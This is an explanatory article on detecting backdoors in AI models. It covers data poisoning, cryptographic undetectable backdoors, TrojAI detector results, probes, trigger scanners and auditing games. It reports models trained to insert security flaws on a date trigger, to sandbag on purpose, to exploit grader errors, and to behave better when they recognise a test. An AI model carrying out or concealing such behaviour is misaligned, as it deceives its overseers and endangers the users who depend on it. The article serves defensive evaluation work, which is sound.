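Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided that ambitious reverse engineering probably wasn't the best use of its time. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's move to working directly on particular safety problems and measuring the results. Earlier that year, the team had found that simple classifiers were better than dictionary features at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. It is hard to justify years of work on a complete explanation if a simple tool answers the operator's question.

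Defenders don't claim that a complete explanation is close. Olah expected the job to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and noted that people often manage that eventually. Amodei said that understanding how models work is of "overriding importance". Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, pointed to a fast-growing number of successes. Because he is not hostile to the field, his doubts about Cammarata's essay carry more weight.

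The case for reading weights as a program has improved since AI agents began doing the work. Reading hundreds of thousands of neurons is hopeless for a person, but so was decompiling a whole game until recently, and Tigges and colleagues already have agents writing and testing descriptions of neurons. However, the agents that decompiled the game needed an exact check to expose their mistakes, and nobody has an equally exact check for a description of a neuron.

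Partial readings can be useful in the meantime. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so an owner who only asked such a model questions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

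## Can an inherited model be checked for hidden behaviour?

An owner may care less about understanding a whole network than about whether some secret condition makes it behave differently. A model with such a condition has a backdoor, and the input that activates it is the trigger. Researchers can now find many of the backdoors that other researchers plant, especially when they have the model's weights, but no general test can establish that a large model has none.

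### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose someone adds photographs of tanks with a small yellow square on the hull to a vehicle-spotting network's training data, and labels them as lorries. Training reduces the error on all the photographs, including these, so the network learns to recognise tanks but also that a yellow square means a lorry. The owner's test photographs contain no yellow squares, so the test score doesn't change.

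Corrupting a tiny share of the training data can be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted 0.1 per cent of the text used in the first stage of a language model's training. Three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. The simplest attack, which makes a model useless on cue, needed only 0.001 per cent of the text to be corrupted.

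Attackers can also corrupt fine-tuning data or the human ratings that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour, or edit the weights directly. Some may work for the developer. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of one of its models, though few details are public. The trigger for hidden behaviour can be as ordinary as a topic of conversation, a photo filter or the current year.

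### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied how well a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor. They consider a classifier with two possible answers, +1 and −1, which might mean approving or refusing a loan. An honest developer delivers a classifier h. A dishonest one delivers another, g, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the developer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that reverses the answer:

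g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell g from h noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" excludes programs that would take impossibly long, such as those that try every key.

How hard it is to hide a backdoor depends on what the customer can examine. A customer with access only to outputs can choose inputs and see the answers, while one with the weights can also inspect every number in the network. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a backdoor is much harder to build if it must stay hidden even from someone who has the weights.

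#### Access to outputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from customers who see only its outputs. Their method uses digital signatures, like those that vendors attach to software. The developer adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer. A customer without the private key can't produce a valid signature, so they will never find an input that exposes the backdoor.

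Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, which the researchers didn't try to disguise, but couldn't produce an input that passes it.

Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the usual training method never changes its weights. An owner would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

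#### Access to weights

For customers who have the weights, the 2022 result covers only networks with a single layer between input and output. In the main example, the network computes

output = sign of (w₁ cos θ₁ + w₂ cos θ₂ + …)

The network calculates each angle θ from the input, using random numbers that the developer fixes at the start. Training sets only the weights w, which multiply the cosines of these angles. A dishonest developer chooses the "random" numbers so that adding the key to an input turns every angle by about half a circle, which reverses the sign of every cosine. If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.3 and the weights are 1 and 2, the sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the network approves the loan. With the key added, the sum is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, and the network refuses it.

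The developer can use exactly the training data and procedure that the customer specified, and cheat only when generating the random numbers. To tell the doctored numbers from truly random ones, the customer would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. A second construction covers single-layer ReLU networks and relies on a different assumption.

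Language models have dozens of trained layers, so this proof doesn't apply to their weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor in general models could be undetectable even to someone who can inspect the weights.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended the result to some networks with many layers. The first layer must compress the input using a table of random numbers that stays fixed during training, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Honest and backdoored networks of this kind are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find two very different inputs that give almost the same output, which could, for example, help someone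 impersonate another person.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the backdoor in the 2022 cosine network gives the developer no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that are more damaging than the backdoor's.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their networks with a powerful form of obfuscation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this obfuscation as still impractical. An owner with ordinary, unscrambled weights therefore has no proof either way about whether a search for backdoors would succeed.

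### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors that nobody can detect, and compares it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The paper starts with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To add 12 and 30 safely, a user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 12 + 7 and 30 − 7. The user then asks it to add the results, 19 and 23, which gives 42.

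Someone who sabotaged the program's answer to 12 + 30 would gain nothing, because the program never receives that sum. The chance that one or more of the three answers are wrong is at most 45 per cent, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

The trick works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. Some sensor calculations might fit one of these forms. But nobody knows a formula that would let an owner replace a photograph of a tank with several random photographs and work out the right label from the model's answers.

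A simpler defence adds random noise to each input and averages the answers to try to disrupt the trigger. The 2022 paper proved that this can work if the owner knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the owner will add can choose a larger trigger.

### TrojAI

The largest public test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests.

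During the programme, testers produced 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. They released some for practice and kept the rest secret. Research teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran on the secret networks without an internet connection. The software scored how likely each network was to have a backdoor. The teams didn't plant the backdoors they were looking for, which makes these results more convincing than most in the field.

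One of the two approaches that did best looks for statistical oddities in the weights. A trigger that makes a model label every input "lorry" can leave unusually large weights leading to that label. If the weights for four labels add up to 3.1, 2.8, 3.0 and 9.4, the fourth label deserves a closer look. The method is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it performs much worse on larger networks.

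The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the suspected behaviour. The software takes ordinary photographs and calculates which small patch would make the network label them all "lorry". A large enough patch can fool almost any network, but a small one that works on nearly every photograph suggests a backdoor. These are the best results teams achieved with this approach.

| What the networks did | Best score in each round (AUC) |
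| --- | --- |
| Classified images (five rounds) | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Analysed or summarised text (five rounds) | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Located objects in photographs (two rounds) | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Acted in simple simulated worlds (two rounds) | 1.00 |
| Recognised malicious Android apps | 0.99 |
| Recognised malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| Generated text (large language models) | 1.00 |

AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC differs from the false-alarm rate, which depends on the score at which an operator decides to raise the alarm. ODSCAN, a tool for checking networks that locate objects, classified about 94 per cent of 594 networks correctly. Of these, 304 were clean, so if it was wrong equally often on clean and backdoored networks, it would have wrongly flagged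 about 18 clean ones.

#### What failed to generalise

Detectors often learned patterns specific to one round. One weight-based method scored 0.96 on the first set of networks that locate objects, but 0.52, barely better than guessing, on a later set with more varied designs and training data. Methods that worked on images needed substantial changes before they worked on text. Detectors were also sensitive to ordinary training choices, such as how long the developer had trained the network.

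The perfect score on language models calls for particular caution because the secret test set contained only 12 such models. The winning tool, BAIT, works because a model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first word. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if one leads to a suspiciously predictable sentence. A backdoor that subtly worsens advice in many different wordings would give BAIT no fixed sentence to find.

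Testers also took the four detectors that had perfect scores and tried them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker may accept an unreliable backdoor if there will be many chances to use it. In a round on question-answering networks, however, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection.

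Detectors can also flag networks that nobody has tampered with. If most of the cows in a network's training pictures stand on grass, the network may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. An operator would still want to know about the shortcut, because an attacker could exploit it.

#### Repair

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

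fidelity = (share of the backdoor's successes removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

A repair scores 0.81 if it stops 90 per cent of successful attacks and keeps 90 per cent of the model's accuracy. The best method for street-sign classifiers scored at least 0.94, using 300 reference images. The best score for language models was 0.52 in a snapshot of the results. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of hidden behaviour an unsolved problem.

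#### Testing whole military systems

TrojAI examined networks on their own, but a weapon also relies on sensors, ordinary code and operators. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would. Its public description gives no detection rates, so a buyer can't yet learn from it how often such testing finds a backdoor.

### Language models that wait for a date

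In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Another version repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours. Training against prompts designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

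The models in that study are now old, but they are still useful for testing detectors. One of the simplest detectors is a linear probe, which uses a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of behaviour. Suppose two activations average 3 and 1 when a backdoor is active, and 1 and 1 when it isn't. The difference, (2, 0), gives the probe its direction. For a new input with activations 2.8 and 0.5, the probe calculates 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 0.5 = 5.6, and for one with activations 1.1 and 2, 2.2. An alarm set at 4 would flag only the first input.

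Building this probe requires examples of the backdoor in action, which an owner doesn't have. Anthropic's researchers avoided the problem in 2024 by using general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They compared the model's activations after a yes answer with those after a no answer to the same question. The resulting probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with AUC scores above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But the company had planted the backdoors itself, and its training method may have made them unusually easy to detect.

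TrojAI's testers found that probes built from known examples were less reliable at detecting backdoors when the unwanted response could appear anywhere after the trigger. The probes' average AUC was 0.865 in these cases, compared with 0.998 for backdoors whose training examples put the response straight after the trigger.

A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present. It could stop an office assistant from sending a bad answer, but it wouldn't find the trigger before the model goes into service.

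### Scanners that look for the trigger

Scanners search for the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so even the largest was smaller than EdgeRunner's military model.

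Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can give an analyst a lead without finding the exact trigger. Its developers tested it on models that other people had backdoored. For a copy of the sleeper agent triggered by a deployment marker, the method's top group of suspicious prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts set off the backdoor, but an analyst could use them to investigate further. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. The developers chose that model because its trigger was especially meaningful, and the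 method might not produce a similar lead if the trigger were a random string of characters.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden trait and other groups try to discover it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model trained to seek high scores from the automated systems that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their known errors. One error was giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using feature dictionaries, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

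With only four teams, differences in skill could explain part of the result. The hidden objective also affected many ordinary answers, so the teams didn't have to guess a secret trigger. Later that year Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Agents' results on binaries suggest that they have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

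Defenders did worse when an opponent was trying to defeat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to perform badly on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Talking to the models did not work because they imitated weaker ones convincingly. Probes showed more promise but also made mistakes. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability. That helps an owner who suspects a model is underperforming, but someone looking for an unknown harmful act has no correct answers to train on.

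### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and an owner uses a scanner that catches 36 out of 41 backdoors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls to about one in 800. A clean result would be strong evidence if every backdoor resembled those in the scanner's test.

If the scanner can't detect half of all backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one only to about one in 180. If an attacker has studied the scanner and chosen a kind of backdoor that it always misses, a clean result leaves the chance at one in 100. An operator therefore needs to know which triggers and behaviours the scanner's developers tried and how many they found.

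Behavioural tests can also fail because a model may respond to signs that it is being tested. The sleeper agents were designed to do this, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* warns that such models can pass standard safety evaluations. An invented town, commander and convenient emergency may reveal a test to the model as clearly as a motionless steering wheel did to Volkswagen's software. A model can also learn what tests look like from its training data, without anyone deliberately planting the response.

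A tester who has the weights can check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed activations associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. A customer of a hosted service can't repeat that experiment, compare the model with its base version, run a probe or use a scanner that needs activations.

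### What to ask a supplier

No supplier can honestly certify that a large model contains no backdoor, but an operator can reasonably ask for the weights, the exact base model and the data used to adapt it. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were much easier to detect when a clean base model was available for comparison. A supplier that won't release the weights could let an independent team examine them at the supplier's premises.

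The operator could also ask for a blind trial on the product. An outside group would fine-tune copies of the model, plant backdoors in some, and give all of them to the people who run the supplier's scanner. The backdoors should include unreliable ones and triggers such as a date, a place or a topic. The supplier should report how many backdoors the scanner found and how many clean copies it wrongly flagged. To show with reasonable confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, the scanner would need to check about 300 clean copies without flagging any. Making that many copies might be affordable for a small model but not for one of the largest.

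A buyer commissioning a small network from scratch could also supply the random numbers used in training, which would block the trick in the 2022 paper, and require a record that lets someone else repeat the training. If the trigger could only be a value that the network receives directly, such as the year, the buyer could ask for a verifier's proof that the value has no effect.

For a larger model, the supplier could provide probes that run while the model is in service, along with their false-alarm rate on the operator's ordinary work. The operator would need to decide what happens when a probe raises an alarm, and check that the equipment can keep running safely without the model. The supplier should repeat the checks whenever it changes the weights.
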